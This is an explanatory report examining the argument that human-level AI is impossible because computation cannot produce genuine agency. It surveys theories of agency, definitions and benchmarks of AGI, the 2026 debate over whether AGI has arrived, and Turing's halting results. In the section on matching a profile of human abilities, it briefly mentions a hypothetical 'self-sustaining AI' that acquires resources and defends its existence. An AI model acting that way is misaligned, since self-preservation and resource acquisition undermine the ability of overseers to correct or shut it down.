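# Is Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Possible If Computation Cannot Produce Agency?

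## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Human-level artificial intelligence, which engineers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be a machine that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Researchers have pursued something like it since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Most of the debate about AGI today is about when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be. A smaller group of biologists and philosophers argue that it cannot arrive at all, at least on a computer, because computers lack agency, the capacity to act. Bacteria and people both act on their own behalf, but in these critics' view a computer works only on behalf of the people who build and use it, so it can imitate an agent but never be one. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) makes nearly all of this case, and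 *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives an earlier version.

Their reasoning, which goes here by the name of the agency argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-level intelligence requires genuine agency.
2. No computation produces genuine agency.
3. Artificial intelligence is computation.

Therefore, human-level artificial intelligence is impossible.

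The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are all true, its conclusion must be true too. Suppose an artificial system had human-level intelligence. It would then have genuine agency (premise 1). But it would also be a computation (premise 3), and no computation has genuine agency (premise 2), so the system would both have and lack genuine agency. In symbols, the premises are H(x) → G(x), C(x) → ¬G(x) and A(x) → C(x), and the conclusion is A(x) → ¬H(x), where H stands for human-level intelligence, G for genuine agency, C for being a computation and A for being an artificial intelligence.

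The argument's terms must keep the same meaning throughout. "Genuine agency" is the capacity to act on one's own behalf, which critics of AI attribute to organisms but not to programs. What this capacity consists in is disputed, but the term must refer to the same thing in premises 1 and 2. "Is computation" has to mean that the system's intelligence comes from computation alone, since every real computer also does other physical things, such as giving off heat. A conclusion that something is impossible needs premises that hold for every artificial system anyone could build, not only for current products. Jaeger is more cautious than this. He calls AGI "extremely unlikely" within the current algorithmic framework and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues make the stronger claim that no system equivalent to a universal Turing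 machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can fully attain AGI, even with a robot body.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Denying that human-level intelligence requires agency means holding that something could do all the intellectual work of a person without having aims of its own. Anyone who holds this must explain how such a system would cope with work that seems to call for aims, such as deciding which problem is worth solving. Denying premise 2 means holding that some program, once it runs, acts on its own behalf. That requires an account of agency which a program can satisfy, and a reason to think that the running program is a real case of agency and not a model of one. Denying premise 3 is odder, because it is compatible with agreeing with the critics about everything else. It means holding that people could build an intelligence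 that is artificial and yet does more than compute. Human-level AI would then be possible, though no program on an ordinary computer would be an example of it. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, take a similar view of consciousness. They hold that abstract computation will not produce it, but that an artefact with the right physical dynamics might.

### Computation, programs and machines

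A child who does long multiplication on paper follows an algorithm. Each step is definite and needs no judgement, and anyone who takes the same steps gets the same answer. Jaeger uses the word in much the same way, for any series of exact logical or mathematical steps that reliably carries out a calculation. His definition allows a procedure to run forever, to run several strands in parallel, and to choose at random from a fixed set of permitted operations at any step. It is this broad so that it covers large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Such a model multiplies and adds very long lists of numbers, then draws the next fragment of text at random from the resulting probabilities. Nobody wrote rules of grammar for it, and its behaviour often surprises its makers, but each step is still an exact operation on symbols. Its learning and randomness therefore do not take it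 outside computation in the sense that premise 3 requires.

A program is an algorithm in a code that a machine can execute, and the machine is the physical device. One laptop can run both a chess program and an accounting program, and the same chess program can run on a laptop or in a data centre. Modern computers allow this because they hold the program in memory together with the data it works on, so a machine can be given a new task by changing the contents of its memory without changing its circuits. Engineers keep hardware and software as separate as they can to preserve this flexibility. Premise 2 is the claim that nothing becomes an agent by executing the right program, which leaves open whether some physical object might be an agent.

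### Three families of views on agency

In the widest sense, an agent is anything that acts on something else, as acid acts on metal. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe an agent more narrowly, as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. They hope nobody will dispute this description, but philosophers disagree about what it takes to do something "by itself" and to have a goal.

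One family of views holds that to act is to act for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces the modern form of this view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that a person acts intentionally when a goal, together with a belief about how to reach it, makes sense of what the person does. If someone turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as an action only because it is the same event as turning on the light, which the person did intentionally.

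On a functional account of agency, a system is an agent because of what its states do, regardless of what it is made of. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, set three conditions: the system models the world, uses that model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably performs the action with the highest expected utility. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, instead describe agency in terms of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy, meaning the exercise of the other six more or less without outside control.

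The remaining accounts tie agency to the way living things are organised. For Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by norms. Doing these things must also help to keep it in existence. Jaeger bases the same idea on autopoiesis, the continuous self-production of a living system, and derives from it the intrinsic goal of staying alive.

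These families overlap. Davidson also held that reasons are causes, and the theory that grew out of his work makes the capacity to act depend on functional organisation, because beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the right movements in the right way. A philosopher can therefore belong to the first two families at once, and the open question is then which machines, if any, have beliefs and desires. Davidson thought that having them requires language. Daniel Dennett ties the attribution of beliefs and desires to how well it predicts behaviour, and nothing obvious in his view rules out attributing them to artificial systems. The biological accounts do not all restrict agency to living things either. Barandiaran and colleagues use living cells as their model, but they say the organisation they describe is "not restricted to living organisms".

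### Agency, intelligence, consciousness and free will

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating agency as inseparable from other traits of adult humans, such as intelligence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a 2026 paper on deception in language models, gives bacteria and the Venus flytrap as examples of agency without intelligence, since internal states and biological objectives organise what they do. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may be an example of intelligence without agency. Predicting those shapes had defeated biologists for decades, though it is debatable whether AlphaFold is intelligent or merely very good at one thing. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count such programs as agents, because they take no action beyond predicting and categorising. At a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Xabier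 Barandiaran went further and suggested that contemporary AI as a whole may be intelligence without agency (reported in Facal 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*).

Consciousness is also distinct from agency, at least on accounts that attribute agency to single cells. A John Templeton Foundation (2023) report on biological agency opens with a film that the biologist David Rogers made in the late 1950s. It shows a human immune cell crawling among red blood cells after a zigzagging bacterium, which it eventually catches and engulfs. Few people suppose that the cell felt anything. Roli and colleagues likewise ascribe "choice" to bacteria, meaning only selection among possible behaviours that depends partly on the organism's own organisation, without awareness or cognition. Conversely, a conscious person can get what he wants without acting. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be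 rid of the weight of the man he is holding on a rope, and who is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens.

Some philosophers hold that agency requires subjective experience. On their view, the immune cell is not an agent, so it is not a counterexample. But this requirement needs its own argument and should not be an unstated assumption of the agency argument. Bishop and Nasuto's conclusion that computation cannot produce consciousness supports premise 2 only if agency requires consciousness.

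Free will requires more than agency. A cat stalking a bird has a goal and pursues it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they also care about which of their desires move them, and can want to be rid of a desire. If free will consists in that sort of reflection, the cat is an agent without free will. Moral responsibility requires still more, or at least something different. A toddler who pulls the cloth off a table does it on purpose, but no sensible person blames her. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have the "commitment-bearing agency" that he thinks moral responsibility requires, and he identifies that agency with the kind of free will relevant to responsibility. A program could lack all of this and still be an agent in the way that the toddler is.

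### Four test cases

This report uses four systems as test cases. The simplest is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. The second is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. It moves in short straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so on the whole it travels towards the food. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast this kind of active movement with being carried by a current, where the cell may end up in the same place without having done anything.

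The third is a chess program. AlphaZero is a good example because it learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and made moves that experts found novel. The last is an AI agent that writes software. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI agent as a computational entity that persists over time, initiates actions, pursues goals and interacts continuously with its environment. A user describes a fault, and the program reads the files, writes a change, runs the tests and uses the error messages in its next attempt. It may repeat this for hours. "AI agent" is an engineering term, and applying it to a program does not imply that the program has genuine agency. The field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses "agent" for anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on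 it through effectors, which includes a thermostat.

| Case | Acting for reasons | Functional accounts | Living organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No. Nobody needs to credit it with beliefs or wants to predict what it will do. | Barely. It has one fixed response and no model of the room. | No. Its maker supplies its parts and its owner sets the temperature. |
| Bacterium on a sugar gradient | No, on most versions. It has no beliefs or intentions. | Yes, to a low degree, if agency is graded. Probably not if it requires weighing up alternatives with a model of the world. | Yes. It is the standard example. |
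| Chess program | Disputed. It depends on whether its estimates of a position can count as beliefs. | Yes, within the game. | No. Losing costs it nothing, and playing does not keep it in existence. |
| AI agent that writes software | Disputed. It can state reasons, but critics deny that beliefs and desires lie behind them. | Yes, to a higher degree, though people set its final goal. | No. It serves a user's goal and does not produce or maintain itself. |

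Some of the verdicts in the table are close calls. Chai and Railton put a motion-sensitive light switch at the bottom of their scale, and the thermostat belongs beside it. They see little reason to deny agency to a sponge larva that swims towards light or a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the bacterium is a similar case. They are careful about the software-writing agent, noting that the engineer specifies the task while the system is free to choose sub-goals and plans.

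The bacterium and the chess program change places between the last two columns. Premise 2 is easiest to defend if agency is a matter of living organisation. But every bacterium has agency in that sense, so it takes further argument to show that human-level intelligence depends on it. Premise 1 looks more plausible if agency means weighing reasons and revising one's aims, but then it is much less obvious that no program could qualify. A critic who establishes premise 1 for one kind of agency and premise 2 for another has not established the conclusion. This shift is easier to notice with the labels that the philosopher Jeff Sebo uses, as Facal reports them: minimal agency, which is goal-directed and adaptive; intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires; and rational agency, which adds reflection on them.

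Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, describes a related difficulty in philosophy, where theorists who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. A theorist who starts from bacteria has the opposite problem of accounting for human intentional action.

The main defenders of the agency argument are Jaeger, a philosopher and biologist in Vienna, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman. Bishop and Nasuto are allies on the subject of consciousness, as are John Searle and Alexander Lerchner, whose work they draw on. Keshet and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi deny that present language models are agents, but not on biological grounds. The functionalists oppose the argument, from Hilary Putnam in the 1960s through Dennett to Chai and Railton. *Against Coercion* (2026) also takes the functionalist side and defends the view that future AI systems could be genuine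 digital agents. Barandiaran is harder to place, because he denies that today's systems are agents, but the definition he wrote with Di Paolo and Rohde allows for artificial agents.

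## Does human-level intelligence require agency?

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "human-level" means. Some researchers mean that a machine matches people's performance on tasks, and others mean that it can do people's jobs. A third group compares machines with a profile of human cognitive abilities. Jaeger requires the capacities that make up a human mind, and he counts setting one's own goals among them, which makes premise 1 close to true by definition. On the other three definitions, premise 1 is a prediction that no machine will perform well enough unless it acts on its own behalf.

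Early definitions of AGI differ on whether they include agency. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that people could use in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud's definition mentions no goals. In 2001 Shane Legg independently suggested the term to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book describes AGI as having "autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve many kinds of problem.

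### Matching people at tasks and jobs

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, gives the thresholds. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The lowest grade, "emerging", means performing as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is a narrow virtuoso. The AI systems of about 2024 handled a much wider range of tasks but reached only the emerging grade.

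Morris and colleagues also grade autonomy, on a third scale that describes how people and the system divide the work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, points out that no level of performance or generality requires autonomy. A system could therefore reach the highest level while a person still started and checked every step. The scheme also ignores how a system gets its results. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) explains that Morris and colleagues prefer outcomes because they are easier to test, and that this leaves out consciousness and sentience. Genuine agency is presumably left out for the same reason.

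Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the division of AI into narrow and general is too coarse. They propose five degrees of generality, and a system with the highest degree can do every human cognitive task in every domain. This definition gives the critics more support, because deciding what is worth doing is arguably a cognitive task too.

Definitions that refer to jobs come closer to requiring agency. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this alongside two similar proposals. Nils Nilsson's 2005 "employment test" measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman's "modern Turing test" requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

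A system that passed any of these tests would have to work for long periods without supervision. But someone who works unsupervised may still be working on another's behalf. Suppose the night manager of a warehouse hears that a road has flooded. She decides to reroute the lorries, finds that the second route is too slow, and delays the least urgent deliveries instead. She sets and drops several goals in an hour, all to serve a goal the company set. "Autonomous" in OpenAI's charter seems to mean this kind of independence. The manager is a genuine agent, but the definition does not require that whatever does her job be one.

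### Matching a profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each of the ten domains counts for ten percentage points, and a score of 100% is AGI.

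On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points out of ten for reasoning about new problems, and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can mislead by hiding such differences, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

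The tests hardly measure agency. Planning accounts for one percentage point, which GPT-5 earned. In the sample problem, the system has to plan a fourteen-day trip to three cities, given fixed lengths of stay, a limited set of direct flights and a friend to meet between certain dates. The examiner supplies the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues also define "self-sustaining AI", which could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. This resembles Jaeger's idea of an agent, whose first goal is to go on existing. Hendrycks and colleagues list it separately from AGI and say that such kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI, so in effect they deny premise 1.

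Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind come a little closer to the critics. Their profile has ten faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. Under "executive functions" they list the ability to set and maintain goals. They would give a system the same tasks as a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty. But they judge a system by what it accomplishes and are neutral about how it does so. A program that set useful goals while serving a user would pass the goal-setting test, whether or not it had any goals of its own.

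### Setting one's own goals

Jaeger defines general intelligence using Herbert Roitblat's 2020 list of seven abilities: reasoning, problem solving, learning, using common sense, "autonomously defining and adjusting goals", dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. Jaeger holds that only the first three can be fully formalized, and that algorithms can therefore manage only those. He then argues that whether an algorithm could achieve general intelligence depends partly on whether it can set its own goals, which he thinks only a self-producing system can do.

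The list supports only a weaker claim. The warehouse manager defines and adjusts goals autonomously in an ordinary sense, even though her employer sets her final goal. Jaeger needs a stronger sense, in which the goal arises from the system's own organisation, and it takes a separate argument to show that general intelligence requires goals of that sort.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that people supply generative models with well-structured problems, an architecture and training data, leaving the models only simple computation. He concludes that current and foreseeable models lack the autonomy that AGI needs. This would be a serious failing in a system claimed to be human-level, but a system could overcome it by turning vague requests into well-structured problems, even if the requests still came from someone else. Roitblat's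 conclusion also covers only one family of models, so it does not imply that no computation could do this.

Jaeger could reply that he is free to define general intelligence as he likes. This would protect Premise 1 but make the conclusion much less interesting. The conclusion would then be that no computation has general intelligence in a sense that includes having intrinsic goals, which leaves open whether a computation could do every job and solve every problem that people can. Jaeger allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks.

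Jaeger is clearly making more than a point about words, however. If algorithms cannot deal with common sense or ill-defined situations, they should do badly at tasks that call for them. The results so far are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense, but the questions were easy, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. GPT-5 scored zero for "adaptation", which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on guesses. In 2025 that result would have supported Jaeger's view, but newer models have made large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover.

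### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that the debate about whether human-level AI is possible is over, because it already exists. They start from the informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They do not require a machine to be perfect or to master every field, since no person does either, or to think the way people do. They note that we judge other people's intelligence by conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and they want to judge machines by the same standard.

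Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers. They conclude that we should credit these models with general intelligence, since we credit individual people with it on weaker evidence.

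In reply to the objection that language models lack agency, they admit that today's models form no independent goals and do not act unprompted. Even agents that write software, they concede, usually start work only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and that people confuse it with intelligence because human beings have both.

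Will Conner, one of the philosophers who discussed the article on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, lacking autonomy matters a great deal. Most people would call the Oracle intelligent, but that does not show that it has human-level general intelligence. Daniel Story noticed a related problem. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but call it bias when someone insists on a task that involves a body. The same objection applies to agency. If forming goals is among the cognitive tasks that humans do, a system that never forms them fails at one of those tasks. The word "almost" in the definition may answer this objection, but much then depends on which tasks it lets them leave out.

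Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, including autonomous goal-directed behaviour. Current models, they argue, have no persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to formulate tasks and correct the results. In their main example, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was stated in the input.

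This shows that agreement on one measure can hide a real difference. Studying behaviour can still reveal such differences, since misplaced confidence is part of behaviour and the comparison found it by testing behaviour more thoroughly. The claims about persistent goals and long reasoning date from early 2026, and the length of tasks that AI agents can finish has been growing fast.

The appeal to history is only partly right. Marcus and his co-authors rely on a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter wrote it as

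Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system's way of choosing actions, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The reward comes from the environment, so a system needs to pursue goals to score well, but the formula doesn't require those goals to be its own. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, whose tests leave out persistent goals as well.

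In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models by their outputs at all. We got the concept of intelligence from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands. Language models, however, were built by engineers, who know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not suppose that they are intelligent. He says that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

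That is an odd requirement. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of nerve cells, people would still be intelligent. An explanation of how a system works can also explain its intelligence. Knowing that a model predicts text also leaves much unexplained. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's letter does not support the agency argument either, because he says that AGI is not impossible in principle.

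The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, thinks the question itself is faulty. He says human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. He adds that talk of AGI makes people think of fictional androids such as C-3PO and Commander Data. These characters have aims of their own, which may be why a machine that only answers questions seems to fall short of AGI, however good its answers are. If Magnus is right, premise 1 has no single truth value. Agency may be one of these abilities, and a machine could have most of the others without it.

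### A system that only answers questions

Suppose a machine answers any question as well as the best human expert would, but does nothing until someone asks. It could still choose a research problem, because "Which open problem in this field is most worth working on?" is also a question, and by assumption the machine answers it well. The machine wouldn't raise that question unprompted, but a programmer could write a few lines of code that ask it what to do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. That code adds hardly any intelligence, so if the combination does human-level work, nearly all of the intelligence must already have been in the machine that only answered questions.

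Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, would object that answers alone can never prove intelligence. An enormous look-up table could in principle store a suitable reply to everything a person might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by output, but a weaker one to inferring intelligence from output, because we can often rule the table out. A keyboard with only thirty keys allows about 10^1477 messages of a thousand characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A system that fits in a data centre must therefore produce good answers by a method that needs far less storage than the table. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system can be far smaller than the table, and cites language models as proof. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

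The table also does not show that agency is the missing ingredient. Maudlin requires that a system produce its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours. He says he would find the inference from behaviour to intelligence much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, since the alien would presumably have evolved much as we did. Someone could accept all of this and hold that the table lacks reasoning or understanding rather than agency.

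A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, argues more directly from intelligence to agency, starting from the idea that intelligent action shows skill. An experienced painter and a child may make the same movements with a brush, but only the painter's movements show skill. Skill differs from mindless habit because a skilled person succeeds intentionally, which involves taking oneself to be doing one thing in order to achieve another. If human-level intelligence includes skill, and skill includes intentional action, then premise 1 is true for the kind of agency that consists in acting for reasons. But the commenter sees no barrier in principle to an AI system that represents what it does in this way, and premise 2 still needs a defence for this kind of agency.

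### Long projects and changing goals

Human-level work includes projects that last for months, and nobody can write out all the steps in advance. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out why its website is slow. The agent suspects the database and sets out to speed it up. Measurements show that the database is fine, so the agent drops that goal and looks at the images on the slowest page. It discovers that hardly anyone visits that page and suggests deleting it. It is hard to see how any system, apart from something like Maudlin's table, could finish the job without forming and revising goals along the way.

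Each of these changes serves a further goal. The agent gives up on the database because its goal is a faster site, and it questions the slow page because the company wants a site that people use. A system can revise even quite general goals this way, as long as it has a more general goal to judge them by. A person's goals ultimately serve things she cares about for their own sake, while the AI agent's goals serve what somebody else wants, which is usually enough for doing somebody else's work. On many functional accounts, forming and revising goals this way is already some degree of agency, but it is not yet genuine agency.

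A critic could answer that the best human work depends on caring about it. A scientist may pursue an unpopular idea for twenty years because she cannot stop thinking about it, and someone who had been assigned the idea might not do as well. To support premise 1, though, the critic would have to show that no assigned goal, however general, could lead to the same work. The usual argument for this appeals to the problem of relevance, which is how to pick out what matters from the indefinitely many features of a situation. An organism has a standard for what matters because some things help keep it alive and others harm it. Whether a program can have a good enough standard without being alive is a question about what algorithms can do, which a definition of intelligence cannot settle.

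Models' lack of long-term memory has also made long projects difficult in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues note that users compensate by putting everything a model needs, such as all of a company's code, into the text it reads at each step. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest a separate module that would keep adjusting the model as it learned. If that worked, it would remove one obstacle to long projects, but the model's goals would still come from its users.

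| Meaning of "human-level" | Does it require genuine agency? | How systems stand in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on a wide range of tasks (Morris and colleagues) | No. Autonomy is on a separate scale. | No agreed grade. The systems of about 2024 reached only "emerging". |
| Doing most human jobs (OpenAI's charter, Nilsson) | Not by definition, though it does require long work without supervision. | Not met. People still do most jobs. |
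| A well-educated adult's range of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No. Planning counts, but the examiner sets the goal. | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with nothing for storing new memories. Newer models are stronger. |
| Ten cognitive faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | No. Setting goals counts, but it does not matter how a system does it. | Unknown. The 2026 paper illustrates the method with hypothetical systems only. |
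| The general competence of an individual person (Chen and colleagues) | No. They say that intelligence does not require autonomy. | Met, according to Chen and colleagues. Marcus and his co-authors disagree. |
| The capacities of a human mind (Roitblat's list, as Jaeger reads it) | Yes. A system must set its own intrinsic goals. | Not met, according to Jaeger, and no algorithm will meet it. |

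## What did Turing prove, and does it bear on minds?

Premise 2 is a claim about every possible program. Alan Turing began the mathematics of what programs can and cannot do, and both sides of the debate about AI appeal to his results. He did not prove that a computer can do whatever a brain does, or that no computer can match a human mind, although some people think he proved one or the other.

### The machine of 1936

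In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) proved that no mechanical method can determine, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. The German mathematician David Hilbert had made the question of whether such a method exists famous. To answer it, Turing first had to define exactly what a mechanical method is.

Turing based his model of computation on a person doing sums. In 1936 a "computer" was someone who calculated for a living. Such a person writes symbols on squared paper, though a single long strip of squares would do as well as a page. The person can take in only a few symbols at a glance, so nobody can immediately see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He also needs only a finite number of symbols and "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.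 His next step depends only on the symbols in front of him and his state of mind.

A Turing machine does the same work with a tape, a finite list of internal states and a table of instructions. It scans one square of the tape at a time. The scanned symbol and the current state together determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each digit for rough notes:

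| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prints 0 and moves right | B |
| B | Moves right | C |
| C | Prints 1 and moves right | D |
| D | Moves right | A |

Longer tables of this kind can compute the digits of π, or anything else that a modern computer can calculate.

Turing then showed how to turn any such table into a number. The table above becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Since a machine's instructions can be written as symbols, Turing could design a universal machine that reads them from its tape. It looks up the instruction that fits the current state and symbol of the machine it is imitating, writes out the resulting situation, and repeats. Its own table never changes, but given a description of any other Turing machine, it computes whatever that machine computes.

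Ordinary computers work on the same principle, so with enough memory and time, each can run any program that any other can. No ordinary computer, however fast, can compute something that no Turing machine can. So when Roli and colleagues deny that anything equivalent to a universal Turing machine could fully attain AGI, their claim covers all digital computers.

### The halting proof

A program that counts down from ten soon stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that tells, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. No program can do this, and the usual proof is short:

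1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program and any input. After a finite time it outputs "halts" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. If the output is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs forever", D stops.
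3. D is itself a program, so it has a text. Run D with that text as its input.
4. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong again.
5. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so there is no such program.

There is nothing suspicious about giving a program its own text. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

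Textbooks usually credit Turing with the halting problem proof, but *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Jack Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes the problem to Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing asked instead whether a machine goes on printing digits forever or gets stuck. He knew a short proof that no machine can always tell, but gave a longer one because he worried that the short one might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

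Suppose some machine could perform the test. Then someone could build a second machine that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tests whether each describes a machine that prints forever. It prints the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. This second machine never gets stuck, so it passes the test too, and it has a number of its own. When it reaches that number, it has to work out the next digit of its own output. Its only instruction for doing so is to work out that digit and print it, so it gets stuck. This contradiction means that no machine can perform the test. Turing used this result to show that Hilbert's question has no mechanical solution. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion independently a few months earlier.

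### The Church–Turing thesis

Strictly, these proofs are about Turing machines. To conclude that no mechanical method exists, one also has to accept the Church–Turing thesis, which is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules mechanically.

"Mechanically" has a technical meaning here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method is mechanical, or "effective", if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces the result in a finite number of steps, a person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four conditions. The thesis links this informal idea to an exact one, and Turing thought its status was "something between a theorem and a definition". The evidence for it is still strong. Church, Turing, Emil Post and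 others analysed the idea in very different ways, and all their analyses picked out the same functions.

The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute the behaviour of every physical system, whether or not a person could work it out by hand. Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, was perhaps the first to distinguish Turing's thesis from a claim about machines in general. In 1980 he pointed out that the claim about machines would be false in a Newtonian world, where rods can have any length and messengers can travel at any speed. He then argued that it holds for machines that work in discrete steps without randomness, if their parts have a minimum size and their signals have a maximum speed. His argument does not apply to analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously.

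In 1985 David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed versions of the Church-Turing thesis that cover all physical systems. Deutsch noticed that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate even a system that obeys classical physics, because the system passes through a continuous range of states and the machine has only discrete symbols. Copeland and Oron Shagrir therefore require only that the machine can simulate any finite system to any specified accuracy.

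Nobody knows whether even this weaker claim is true. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a familiar equation could start in a computable state and later violate the thesis, but it is unknown whether such a starting state is physically possible. István Németi and his colleagues described a computer that would solve the halting problem by using the way gravity slows time. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, observe that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on something infinite. These proofs are about mathematical models, so they apply to nature only if nature contains the infinities too.

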